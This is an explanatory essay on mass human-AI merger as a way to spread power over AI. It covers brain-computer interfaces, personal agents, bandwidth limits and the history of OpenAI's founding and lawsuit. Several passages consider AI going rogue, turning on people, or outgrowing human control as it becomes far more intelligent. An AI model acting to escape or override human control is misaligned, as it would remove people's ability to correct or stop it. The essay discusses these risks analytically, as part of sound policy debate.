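# Mass human-AI merger as a way to spread power over AI

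## The argument and the terms it uses

Mass human-AI merger is a proposal to give every person an AI that works as a part of themselves, in the hope that no company, government or machine could then use the most capable AI to dominate everyone else. Founders of AI and neurotechnology companies have put it forward, including Elon Musk, who started the brain-implant company Neuralink.

Merger means an arrangement in which a person and an AI are linked so closely that the AI acts as an extension of that person's will. Elon Musk has something stronger in mind. In Altman (2016), *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, an interview by Sam Altman, Musk compared the AI to a further layer of the brain. It would work with the cortex, which does the deliberate thinking, and the limbic system, which is behind instinct and appetite, much as those two already work together. He also told the blog Wait But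 Why, for its 2017 essay *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, that such a layer could feel like part of oneself. The plainer definition requires only that the AI does what this one person wants, closely enough that other people can treat its acts as that person's acts, whether or not it feels like part of them.

### Three forms of the link

A person can be linked to an AI through electrodes surgically placed in or on the brain, a device that reads brain activity from outside the skull, or just a phone and a software agent with wide permissions. The first two are brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which connect the brain to a computer by reading its activity or stimulating it.

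Implanted BCIs exist as medical devices for people with paralysis. Neuralink's surgical robot inserts flexible threads of electrodes into the brain, and software turns the activity they pick up into computer commands. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reported the company's announcement that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. By then, Neuralink had counted more than 30 participants, and its implant remains experimental. In China, regulators approved an implant named NEO for sale in March 2026, and surgeons in Shanghai gave it to the first commercial patient in July, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026). NEO's electrodes rest on the brain's protective outer layer and drive a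 robotic glove. Only around a hundred people have received implants, according to Will Biederman, whose company hopes to do without them and who is quoted in *The pieces are finally in place* (Constantin, 2026).

BCIs that need no surgery are at an earlier stage, though some simpler wearables that pick up signals from outside the head are already on sale. Biederman's company, Bridge Neurotech, is recruiting volunteers in California for its first human study of a device that reads the brain with ultrasound. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, is also building an ultrasound interface. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* describes it as still in early research.

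Personal AI, meaning an AI agent that works for one person and holds a record of that person's aims and history, is already in mass use. *The keys to your accounts* (Hindustan Times) explains that, unlike a chatbot that answers when someone writes to it, an agent can also start work on a schedule or when an event triggers it, operate websites and apps, and build up a long-running profile of its user. To do this it needs the user's logins and often a credit card. Meta released such an agent, Muse, in September 2026, and people downloaded the app more than 10 million times in a little over a month, according to a count cited in Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*. Not everyone who downloads an app uses it regularly, but the same article put Muse's retention at about the level of ChatGPT's. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants everyone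 to have an agent that understands their goals and works on them around the clock, according to Associated Press' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

An agent of this kind, unlike an implant, gets close to a person by having standing permission to act and enough background to work from a short message. Communication is little faster, since the user still types or taps. Full merger does not exist in any of the three forms. Today's implants carry commands for a cursor or a glove, and today's agents book flights and sort mail.

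### How a brain interface reads an intention

Nerve cells signal by firing brief electrical pulses, and the pattern of firing changes with what a person is trying to do. A brain–computer interface (BCI) uses these patterns. *Brain–Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Rehabilitation* gives the BCI Society's definition of a BCI as a system that measures brain activity and turns it almost immediately into useful output. The system may also send stimulation back into the brain. It picks up the signal, extracts the informative features, translates them into a command and carries the command out.

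*Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* (Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes each step for one user, a 45-year-old man. ALS, a disease of the nerve cells that control movement, had paralysed his arms and legs. The team placed four small grids, with 256 electrodes in all, in a part of his brain that controls speech. The equipment sampled the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second and filtered out noise that many electrodes shared. For each electrode, software then computed how often the voltage crossed a threshold, a sign that a nearby cell had fired, and how strong the signal was overall. These two measures gave a new list of 512 numbers every hundredth of a second.

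A linear decoder then converted the 512 numbers in the list into the speed and direction of a cursor by giving each number a weight and adding up the results. The software learned the weights through practice. When a target on the screen turned green, the man attempted a movement as if he were pushing the cursor towards it, for instance with his right hand on a mouse. At first the computer moved the cursor while the software recorded his brain activity and refitted the weights every two or three seconds. The software also measured the angle between the direction the decoder predicted and the true direction of the target. Random guessing would give an average error of 90 degrees. When the average error fell below 80 degrees, the computer began to blend his decoded movements into the cursor's path, and at 60 degrees it gave him full control. A separate decoder learned to recognise a click from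 another attempted movement, such as closing the hand.

The decoder matches patterns of brain activity to movements that the person has attempted on cue, and does not transcribe thought in general. Other teams have decoded handwriting, speech and the control of a robotic arm in broadly the same way, although *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reports that researchers and prospective users worry that speech decoders might pick up words a person never meant to say aloud. In the cursor study, the man received information back from the computer by looking at the screen, as any computer user does.

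Reading the brain from outside the skull trades detail for coverage. According to Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), a thousand implanted electrodes cover at most 0.001% of the brain, while sensors on the scalp cover all of it but give a blurred picture. Aleph is developing ultrasound hardware, so it has an interest in the comparison. Its method relies on the extra blood that flows to nerve cells when they fire. Sound waves scatter off the red blood cells, and software builds a map of the flow. A decoder would then have to work out from the map what the person intends.

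The bandwidth of such a link is the amount of information it carries between a person and a machine, measured in bits per second. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The cursor in the ALS study averaged 2.90 bits per second. Musk thinks bandwidth determines whether a person merges with an AI or merely uses one. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI says it expects AI to be able to interpret a person's intent from limited and noisy signals. A low-bandwidth link might then be enough, if the AI interprets those signals accurately.

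### Why AI might concentrate power

Concentration of power means that a few people, firms or governments can decide for everyone else without an effective check. A rich company or a large army does not meet this definition if courts, voters, rivals or its own members can stop it.

Skilled people are an important check on power. Anyone who wants to do something that most people oppose has so far needed many of them, and they can refuse, resign or go to the newspapers. It also takes more than twenty years to raise and train an engineer, and no employer can copy a good one.

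An AI that could do skilled work would loosen both limits. A trained model is a large file of numbers that its owner can copy quickly and cheaply. Each running copy needs compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI, which the owner can buy. Suppose, for illustration, that one chip ran one copy and that one copy did the work of one engineer (real ratios differ). A firm with 100,000 chips would have the equivalent of 100,000 engineers, and it could double that number by buying another 100,000 chips. Their work would help to pay for more chips. Unlike an employer who hires people, the firm would not have to find, persuade or keep these workers.

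A big enough head start might then become a decisive lead, which would let its holder impose its will on all rivals. Wait But Why compares this to a magic wand whose owner could stop anyone else from making one. In his interview with Altman, Musk also worried that a dictator or a foreign intelligence service, for example, could steal the AI from a well-meaning owner. He concluded that no single company or small group of people should control advanced AI.

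Easy copying could also spread power over AI. If copies cost little, many people could each have one, particularly where a developer publishes the trained parameters for others to run and change (an open-weights model). The merger proposal concerns what else people would need, besides a copy, to stand up to a firm or a state.

### The five premises

Musk's supposition in 2016 was that anyone who wanted the link could have it. Granting that much, the argument needs five premises.

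1. A close link gives a person the use of an AI's capability.
2. What a person can then do depends on that person's mind more than on how many computers they own.
3. No firm or government can steer or withdraw the capability.
4. Those who get it first do not keep a decisive lead.
5. Many people of comparable power restrain anyone who tries to dominate.

The conclusion is that nobody controls AI over everyone else.

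Premise 1 concerns only the person and the machine. Musk's reasoning, as Wait But Why reports it, is that a person typing on a phone with two thumbs communicates too slowly for a fast AI to wait for, so the AI goes ahead without them. A faster link would keep the person involved. Personal agents need a different argument, because they leave the user as slow as before. The user gains an agent's capability by delegating to it, so the premise is true to the extent that the agent does what the user would have chosen. In both cases, "an AI's capability" has to mean something near the capability of a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time. Otherwise the person would still be far behind whoever ran the best model.

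Musk does not mention compute in the 2016 interview, but his argument depends on premise 2, which assumes that results are limited more by human judgement than by compute. Judgement here means deciding what is worth doing and noticing when the work has gone wrong. Suppose two people have identical links, but one rents a thousand times as much compute as the other. If results grow with the number of copies at work, that person will get far more done, and giving everyone the same link would leave the old inequality in place. If human judgement is the scarce resource, most of the thousand copies would sit idle waiting for direction, and the two people would get roughly similar amounts done.

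Premise 3 is about who else can control the link between a person and the AI. An interface operator is the company that runs the device, software, model or account through which a person reaches the AI. It might steer the AI by changing what it recommends or refuses to do. It might also withdraw the AI by closing the account, raising the price or going out of business, and a government might order it to do any of these. According to Shivam's *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*, Muse and Google's agent Gemini Spark both run in their makers' clouds, though users can review or limit what the agents may access. If premise 3 fails, an operator or government could take away the power people gained.

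Premise 4 concerns timing, since no technology reaches everyone at the same time. According to Wait But Why, there is reason for optimism about the makers of AI, because if a laboratory publishes its discoveries, thousands of others will be close to finishing when the first one succeeds. The premise also has to cover users, because a person or an army with a working link some years before the rest might use that time to make sure the rest never caught up.

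Musk illustrated premise 5 with Superman. A single Superman with Hitler's character would be a catastrophe, whereas "if everyone's from planet Krypton, that's great". Wait But Why describes a system of checks and balances in which millions of people each control a little of the world's AI and can defend themselves with it, so that no one person can easily do mass harm. The essay concedes that people with so much more power are a frightening prospect. Besides equality, the premise requires that defence be feasible against the attacks one empowered person could mount, and that enough of the others notice in time and be willing to act.

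The conclusion is only that the world would have no master. People could still be unequal, and they might not choose well together. Musk claims more when he speaks of billions of merged people who "collectively, make decisions about the future", because the absence of a master doesn't by itself give people a way to make decisions together.

### A different claim, about alignment

Musk also claims that merger would keep AI aligned with people, meaning that it would pursue the aims they intend. He told Wait But Why that the more separate an AI is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them, and that a tight enough link would make it part of its user and so remove the conflict. This claim is easy to confuse with the one about power, but it addresses the danger of AI going rogue, whereas the five premises address the danger of a small group monopolising it. In the 2016 interview, Musk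 offered widespread merger as a solution to both, saying that nobody need fear an AI dictator "because we are the AI, collectively".

Either danger could arise without the other. An AI that perfectly obeyed one ministry would be aligned with its owners but would still concentrate power. A billion people might each have an equally strong AI, with no firm or state in charge, and every copy could still have the same hidden flaw in its aims. Spreading AI widely may help somewhat with rogue systems. Wait But Why expects many AIs with varied goals to be harder to lose control of than a single one, but that benefit depends on the goals actually varying.

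The definition of merger already assumes a good deal of alignment, because an AI that misreads or overrides its owner's will is not an extension of that will. The argument about power therefore assumes that each person's AI is loyal. Even guaranteed loyalty would not determine who pays for the computers or who can disconnect people from their AIs.

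## Where the argument came from: OpenAI and Neuralink, 2015 to 2026

Nobody has published the five premises as a list. Musk and Altman stated them separately between 2015 and 2017, in a company announcement, a few interviews and a blog post, while they were running a laboratory based on these ideas and trying to keep Google from building advanced AI first. Many of their emails later became public through a lawsuit, and they show what the founders were prepared to give up once safety and money became obstacles.

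### The announcement of December 2015

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was coming anyway, he wrote, it seemed better for someone other than Google to build it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence. Google owned DeepMind, an AI laboratory co-founded by Demis Hassabis. Musk feared DeepMind too, and in a 2016 email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* he complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

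On 11 December 2015 Musk and Altman became co-chairs of OpenAI, a new non-profit laboratory. Its announcement, *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), promised research free from any need to earn a return. Donors including Musk, Altman, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business had committed $1 billion, but the laboratory received much less. OpenAI (2024), in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, reports less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. The merger argument grew from their statement that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and, "in the spirit of liberty", should spread broadly and evenly.

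Copies of the sentence differ on how broadly AI should be distributed. On OpenAI's website, it now ends with "as possible". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, posted the press release on the day it came out, and that copy, in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, ends with "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* quoted the longer ending from OpenAI's own website at the time. Since two separate copies agree, OpenAI most likely changed the sentence later, although the page still carries its original date.

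The older ending made safety a limit on distribution, so OpenAI could have held back something dangerous without going against its founding statement. The shorter ending has no such limit, which is odd because OpenAI has become more willing to hold things back since 2015. The change may only have been meant to tidy an awkward phrase. But the founders did have a limit in mind. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) reproduces a November 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the laboratory released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

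### Many AIs, each tied to a person

Musk explained the phrase about human wills to the journalist Steven Levy, who interviewed OpenAI's leaders for the online magazine Backchannel. Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread* reproduces the exchange. Musk said that some people favour many AIs and others a small number, and that "probably many is good". When Levy asked what he meant by human will, Musk described a world in which each person is "essentially symbiotic with AI", as opposed to one large central intelligence that people would see as separate from themselves. He said that people use email, social media and phone apps without thinking of them as separate beings, and that these already make their users superhuman.

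He did not mention implants in that answer. The 2015 version of merger needed only software that a person treats as part of themselves, which is close to what companies now sell as a personal agent. His contrast also leaves out the common commercial arrangement in which one company runs a central model and gives each customer a personal account. Such a system is both a large central intelligence and an extension of the individual, because one company runs it but people use it as their own.

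Musk added the brain interface to the argument in an interview that Altman recorded in September 2016. He ranked AI as the thing most likely to affect humanity's future, followed by genetics and then a high-bandwidth connection to the brain. He said that he was predicting a merger with AI more than advocating it, that it was the best alternative he could come up with, and that somebody else might find a better one. At least at the start, he was less worried about AI developing a will of its own than about what people would do with it. He said that he and Altman had created OpenAI to keep the technology out of the hands of a few. But he also said that spreading the technology "needs to be combined with" a fast link to the cortex, and his claim that people would collectively be the AI depended on having both.

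Tim Urban's 2017 essay on his blog Wait But Why, which introduced Neuralink to a wide readership, combined these two halves into one plan. Urban borrowed Lincoln's phrase "of the people, by the people, for the people" to describe it. OpenAI would ensure that people in general built AI and that it served them, and Neuralink would make it part of them. Musk defended the plan with the usual argument for democracy, telling Urban that a philosopher king would be fine if one could be had, but that most dictators turn out to be horrible.

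In Urban's account, each company addresses one of the two dangers Musk saw. OpenAI was meant to prevent a monopoly by publishing its discoveries. Neuralink was mainly a defence against rogue AI, which Urban thought might be by far the larger danger. If OpenAI stops publishing, the plan loses the part that was meant to prevent a monopoly. A better brain interface does not replace it, because a person with an excellent link still needs somebody to supply the AI.

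Urban doubted that even a link to the whole brain would let people think nearly as fast as a computer. Musk agreed that it would not solve every problem, but said that raising bandwidth by orders of magnitude would help and was "directionally correct", and asked why anyone would go in another direction. He saw the alternative as people becoming useless or something like a pet, and added that ending up as a house cat would be a good outcome. His argument is a reason to build the interface, but it doesn't show that a person would keep control of an AI that still thought much faster than they did.

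He also did not want digital superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to get too far ahead of the interface. In 2017 he guessed that people without disabilities would be able to use one in 8 to 10 years, or between 2025 and 2027, depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked for patients. Ramez Naam, a technologist whom Urban also interviewed, thought it might take 50 years before people began to get implants for reasons other than disability. So far Naam's caution looks more justified, and AI has advanced much faster than the implants.

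### Altman's version

Later in 2017, Altman argued in a short blog post, *The Merge*, that people were already a few years into merging with AI. The merge could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He thought it was probably humanity's best hope, because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. Without it, humans might serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.

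Altman's case is almost entirely about conflict between humans and machines. He does not discuss who would own the AI, or whether one firm might end up with most of it. His evidence that the merge has begun is also a problem for anyone who hopes it will empower individuals. Phones tell people what to do, he wrote, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines decide what they think, all through algorithms that pursue whatever goals their makers set. He admitted that he found it very hard to resist them himself. By the definition used here, that is the reverse of merger, because the person acts as an extension of the company's will. Altman seems to have regarded it as an early stage of the same process, and one that probably nobody could stop. He ended by asking for worldwide coordination.

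Altman has since become less keen on surgery. At a press dinner some years later, he said he would definitely not sew anything to his brain, but would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, perhaps through a read-only device (eWeek, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech*). Merge Labs' ultrasound approach fits that preference. His public language about people has also changed. The Nation (2026) contrasted his May 2026 statement that OpenAI wants tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them, with the 2017 post, which talked of designing our own descendants.

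### From sharing the science to sharing the benefits

The promise to publish began to weaken within a month of the announcement. On 2 January 2016 Hassabis wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might make the world more dangerous, and he linked to a blog post, *Should AI Be Open?*, that gave some of the reasons. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the thread from the court record. Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to Musk that if AI improves very suddenly once it reaches a certain point (a "hard takeoff"), and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enormous amounts of hardware to build an unsafe AI.

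Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. To him, "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup".

Musk had therefore already agreed that OpenAI would not always publish when, eight months later, he told Altman that it existed to spread AI technology. The two positions are compatible if spreading the technology means letting everyone use it, but they conflict with the plan in Urban's essay, which appeared more than a year after the email and relied on others being able to build the technology. A laboratory that stops publishing as it nears success stops helping its rivals when they need it.

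OpenAI gave the public some notice of the limit on an early version of its mission page. It promised not to keep information private for private benefit, but expected in the long term to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. Sutskever's worry was serious, and it's hard to see how anyone who wants AI spread widely can avoid it, since whatever lets honest rivals catch up also helps dishonest ones. By 2017, the founders had a second reason to change course, unrelated to safety.

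### The dispute over control

The second reason was compute. In a June 2017 email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever explained to Musk that a large cluster had once let a company run more experiments but not finish one very big experiment sooner, so a university laboratory could still compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to spread a single experiment across hundreds of chips, which made the smallest cluster on which anyone could hope to compete 10 to 100 times larger. In July Sutskever listed what OpenAI would need to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. He thought it could be done with less than $10 billion of hardware, and one item on his list was to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

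The founders had wanted to stop one company from getting too far ahead, and they were now trying to do that from behind. They agreed that a non-profit could not raise the money and that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, but they couldn't agree on who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with a majority of the shares and initial control of the board. In a mid-September email he proposed that investors, mostly himself, should appoint four directors and the other founders three, so that he would "unequivocally have initial control". He expected this to change quickly. On a board of 16 he would have about a quarter of the influence, the least he was comfortable with.

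On 20 September Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote to refuse. Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI, but the proposed structure would let him, and the negotiation had persuaded them that absolute control was very important to him. They wrote that they shared his worry about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", so it was a bad idea to "create a structure where you could become a dictator if you ...". They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected with his political goals. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

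OpenAI chose which of these emails to publish while defending itself against Musk in court, so the selection is unlikely to be neutral. Even so, in their letter of 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman clearly applied the merger argument's own reasoning to the people who had proposed it. They objected that nobody should have to rely on Musk's intentions, which they did not claim were bad, and that a structure safe only in good hands should not be built.

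In early 2018 Musk told the others that everyone except Google was heading for irrelevance, and suggested that OpenAI merge into Tesla. They declined, and he left in February. That December he told them that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that they should raise billions a year immediately "or forget it". In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the non-profit, that limited investors' returns. Altman later told Musk that he had seen no other way to raise the capital and still "give the AGI to humanity". In 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

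### What the court decided

Musk started a rival company, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI the following year. His lawyers called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, its largest backer, as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). OpenAI responded by publishing Sutskever's email and Musk's "Yup". At trial Musk sought up to $134 billion in damages, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), or $150 billion, according to Free Press Journal. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the 2025 restructuring.

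On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The time limit was three years for his claim that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, and two years for his claim that its leaders had enriched themselves unjustly. The verdict was advisory, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it. Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found a claim out of time, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal.

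The case was still open in August 2026, according to Mondaq's Chinese-language legal commentary *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. The judge had not issued the separate final judgment that would let Musk appeal before the rest of the case ends, and Musk had not filed a formal notice of appeal. (The appeal described in International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* belongs to a different suit, which xAI brought over trade secrets.) The remaining claims are mostly about competition. Musk and xAI say that OpenAI and Microsoft used exclusive deals over investment, technology and computing power to shut out rivals. The judge has expressed doubt about these claims, given the "fierce competition" among AI companies, and appointed a mediator on 1 July.

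The jury never reached the question of whether anyone can hold a laboratory to its founders' promise that its AI will belong to everyone if the laboratory later changes its structure. This is the important question for the merger argument. Until a court decides it, people who depend on such promises are relying on company policy.

### A personal AGI for everyone

Altman and Jakub Pachocki, another of OpenAI's leaders, set out the company's current policy in *Built for broad benefit*, a plan published on 8 June 2026. Its three goals are to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up the economy, and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". They say they want to empower people broadly instead of seeing power gather in a few companies, governments or individuals. They also say that a good future cannot be one in which a small number of institutions control most of the capability.

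Altman and Pachocki keep much of the 2015 announcement. They still say that AI should serve each individual's purposes and reach everyone, and they are, if anything, more explicit about the fear of a few controlling it. But the means have changed. In 2015 the founders promised to encourage publication and share patents, and they thought freedom from financial return would keep the laboratory honest. Altman and Pachocki don't promise to publish research or release trained models, although they list "open ecosystems" among the things that matter. They don't mention brain interfaces either. They offer access to a service, and the company keeps its most capable models on computers that it owns or rents.

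Altman and Pachocki compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America in the 1920s, and the comparison fits this arrangement rather well. Electricity changed people's lives, as they point out. Households got light and refrigeration without owning a power station, but they depended on a supplier that could set the price or cut off the supply.

They come close to stating the second premise, that a person's judgement matters more than the number of computers the person owns, when they write that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing". But they also expect that AI doing AI research will set the pace of progress within a few years, and that by March 2028 AI systems working alongside OpenAI's staff may be doing a significant fraction of its research. If they are right, a company with an automated laboratory has something that a customer with a personal AGI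 lacks, however good the customer's judgement is. As part of their answer, they want an international organisation that could coordinate the leading laboratories and slow them down when necessary, which takes up the call for worldwide coordination at the end of Altman's 2017 post.

### What Musk now expects

Musk's views have moved further than Altman's. In a 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said he did not expect humans to "be in control of something that is vastly more intelligent". He said it would be foolish to assume that people could stay in charge if there were a million times more machine intelligence than biological intelligence. He thought AI might exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five or six years, and that humans would eventually account for less than 1% of all intelligence. These remarks come from *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* by the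 blogger thezvi, who is harshly critical of Musk but quotes him at length.

The forecast is hard to reconcile with Musk's 2017 wish that the interface should come before superintelligence, because an implant still in trials would have to reach billions of people within a few years. He has not renounced merger, and Neuralink continues, but in these passages he looks for safety in giving AI the right values, in particular a wish to understand the universe. He argues that such an AI would be curious about where humanity will go and so would want humanity to continue. As thezvi objects, there is little reason to think that the most interesting thing a powerful AI could do with the universe is to leave humans alone and watch them.

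Musk still says he wants humans to be "along for the ride". In 2017 that was the house cat's position, which people were supposed to avoid by merging. If he is right that they can't avoid it, the number of people who have their own AI makes little difference to the outcome, because their protection depends on the AI's character.

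## What a faster link to AI adds to one person's power

The first premise is that a close link lets a person use an AI's capability. Musk's case for it begins with the claim that words convey thoughts poorly. He told Wait But Why that language is "lossy", a term for file formats that save space by discarding detail. A person can picture a bouquet of flowers clearly, he said, but would need many words to give anyone else even an approximation of it. With a good enough interface, two people could share the idea directly, which he called "consensual telepathy". A person and a computer could also share ideas this way, and work out a strategy or write music together.

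If this is right, a fast enough link would keep a person involved in the AI's work, rather than only consulting it from outside. But the argument assumes that people have thoughts ready to send much faster than they can now speak or type them, and that sending them faster would let people get much more done.

### How much information a person sends

Picking the right square out of 1,024 takes ten yes-or-no questions, or 10 bits, so a person who picks one such square every second sends 10 bits per second. By a common estimate, a letter of ordinary English carries only about one bit, because the letters before it make it easy to guess. A fast typist at 120 words a minute, with five letters a word, types ten letters a second and therefore also sends about 10 bits per second.

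The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed typing, movement, perception and memory and found roughly the same information rate in almost every case. Jiang (2026) describes their survey, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* They counted only information that changes the outcome of a task, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder does not. They estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second while behaviour puts out about 10. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives the same figures.

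Speech can look faster, at about 39 bits per second across 17 languages in the same review. The rate hardly differs between fast and slow talkers because faster languages carry less information per syllable. But that figure counts the information in the sounds. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) reports that Bergey and DeDeo estimated the information in the words at about 13 bits per second. That is close to the figure from Zheng and Meister, who joke that typing through a Neuralink with a huge number of electrodes may end up about as fast as making a phone call.

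Two other neuroscientists, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, have disputed the figure of 10 bits per second. They accept that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought, but argue that it does not hold for the unconscious control of movement, which they say uses most of the nerve cells in the central nervous system and carries most of the information a person processes. If they are right, a fast link could help a surgeon guide a robotic scalpel or a paralysed person move an artificial arm. It would help much less with telling an AI what to do, because deciding what one wants is deliberate thought.

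A more serious gap in the evidence is that Zheng and Meister could only measure people acting through their bodies. Jiang accepts that a faster inner stream of plans might exist and that nobody has measured it, but he doubts that it runs orders of magnitude faster than behaviour, since the brain evolved to control a body. Mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume as they evolved, yet the rhythms of brain activity hardly changed, possibly because muscles work at a similar pace in all mammals. This is suggestive at best, but the burden of proof is on those who expect a much faster link to reveal much faster thought.

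### What brain implants have achieved

Implants have improved quickly. The man in the ALS study described earlier moved his cursor at 2.90 bits per second. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that a participant known as P15 had reached 11.32, and that three participants had beaten the company's previous record of 10.39, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). Neuralink says most able-bodied people are slower, at 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026).

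As Chip.pl points out, the results come from the company's own technical publication, and laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods, so this number alone is not a sound basis for ranking them. It is also too high as a measure of writing speed, because a cursor that picks letters from 30 keys uses nearly 5 bits of choice on each letter, while the letter gives a reader only about one bit. At 11.32 bits per second, a person would write about 28 words a minute. Some Neuralink participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by linking letters to imagined movements of their ten fingers.

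Decoders that read attempted speech are faster. In 2023, Willett and colleagues reached 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, but their system got almost a quarter of the words wrong, according to a table on the website Live in the Future. Accuracy has since improved. Paradromics' *Preclinical Research and Neural Signal Stability* describes a June 2026 paper by the BrainGate research consortium about a man with ALS who had used a speech implant at home for nearly two years. The software got more than 99% of his words right, with no researchers present. This is a large gain for someone who can't speak. But a healthy person talks at around 150 words a minute and can dictate to a phone, so the 62-word decoder would slow that person down.

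Paradromics claims that its rival implant can carry more than 200 bits per second, but that figure comes from a benchmark test, and no patient has communicated at that rate. Jiang separates three quantities that are often all called "bandwidth": how much the hardware can record, how much software can decode from the recording, and how much a person can use, confirm and express. He expects better hardware to help at first by reducing errors. Later gains would depend increasingly on how fast the person forms the next intention.

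Neuralink's progress on reliability may matter more to its participants than the speed record. The signal from a group of nerve cells drifts over time, so participants had to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating their decoders. The company trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings to find patterns that stay stable despite this drift. For some participants, calibration fell from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week.

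### What speed is worth

Suppose someone spends 5 minutes telling an AI what to do and 25 minutes judging the result, and turns to other tasks while the AI works. Each task takes 30 minutes of their attention, so they can handle 2 an hour. If a new interface let them give instructions ten times faster, each task would take 25.5 minutes and they could handle about 2.35 an hour, an increase of about 18%.

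The table shows what happens when the interface also helps with the judging, assuming that reading the result takes 10 of the 25 minutes and thinking about it takes the other 15.

| Change | Minutes stating | Minutes judging | Tasks an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 25 | 2.00 |
| Stating ten times faster | 0.5 | 25 | 2.35 |
| Stating takes no time at all | 0 | 25 | 2.40 |
| Stating and reading ten times faster | 0.5 | 16 | 3.64 |
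| Stating ten times faster, all judging twice as fast | 0.5 | 12.5 | 4.62 |

Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If communicating takes a share p of the time and becomes k times faster, output grows by a factor of 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k). However large k becomes, the factor can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p). In the example, p is one sixth, so even an instant link could raise output by at most 20%.

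The same rule explains why implants can transform a patient's life and still offer little to someone who can type. A 200-word instruction takes 5 minutes to type at 40 words a minute. A person with advanced ALS who spells it out at 2 words a minute needs 100 minutes, and 25 minutes of judging brings each task to just over two hours. A link ten times faster would cut that to 35 minutes, more than tripling the number of tasks that person could do. Results from patients therefore can't show how much a healthy user would gain.

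An interface would have to speed up judgement to do much for a healthy user. Wait But Why describes four levels at which it might, in a scheme that its author worked out with Naam. At the first, a person would think of a question and see the answer as text in the mind's eye. At the second, they would know the answer as if remembering it, and at the third, they would not notice whether a fact came from memory or from the network. At the fourth, they could take in *Moby Dick* and understand it as if they had read it. Naam thinks that all four are possible in time, but that the fourth will take very long, if it ever happens.

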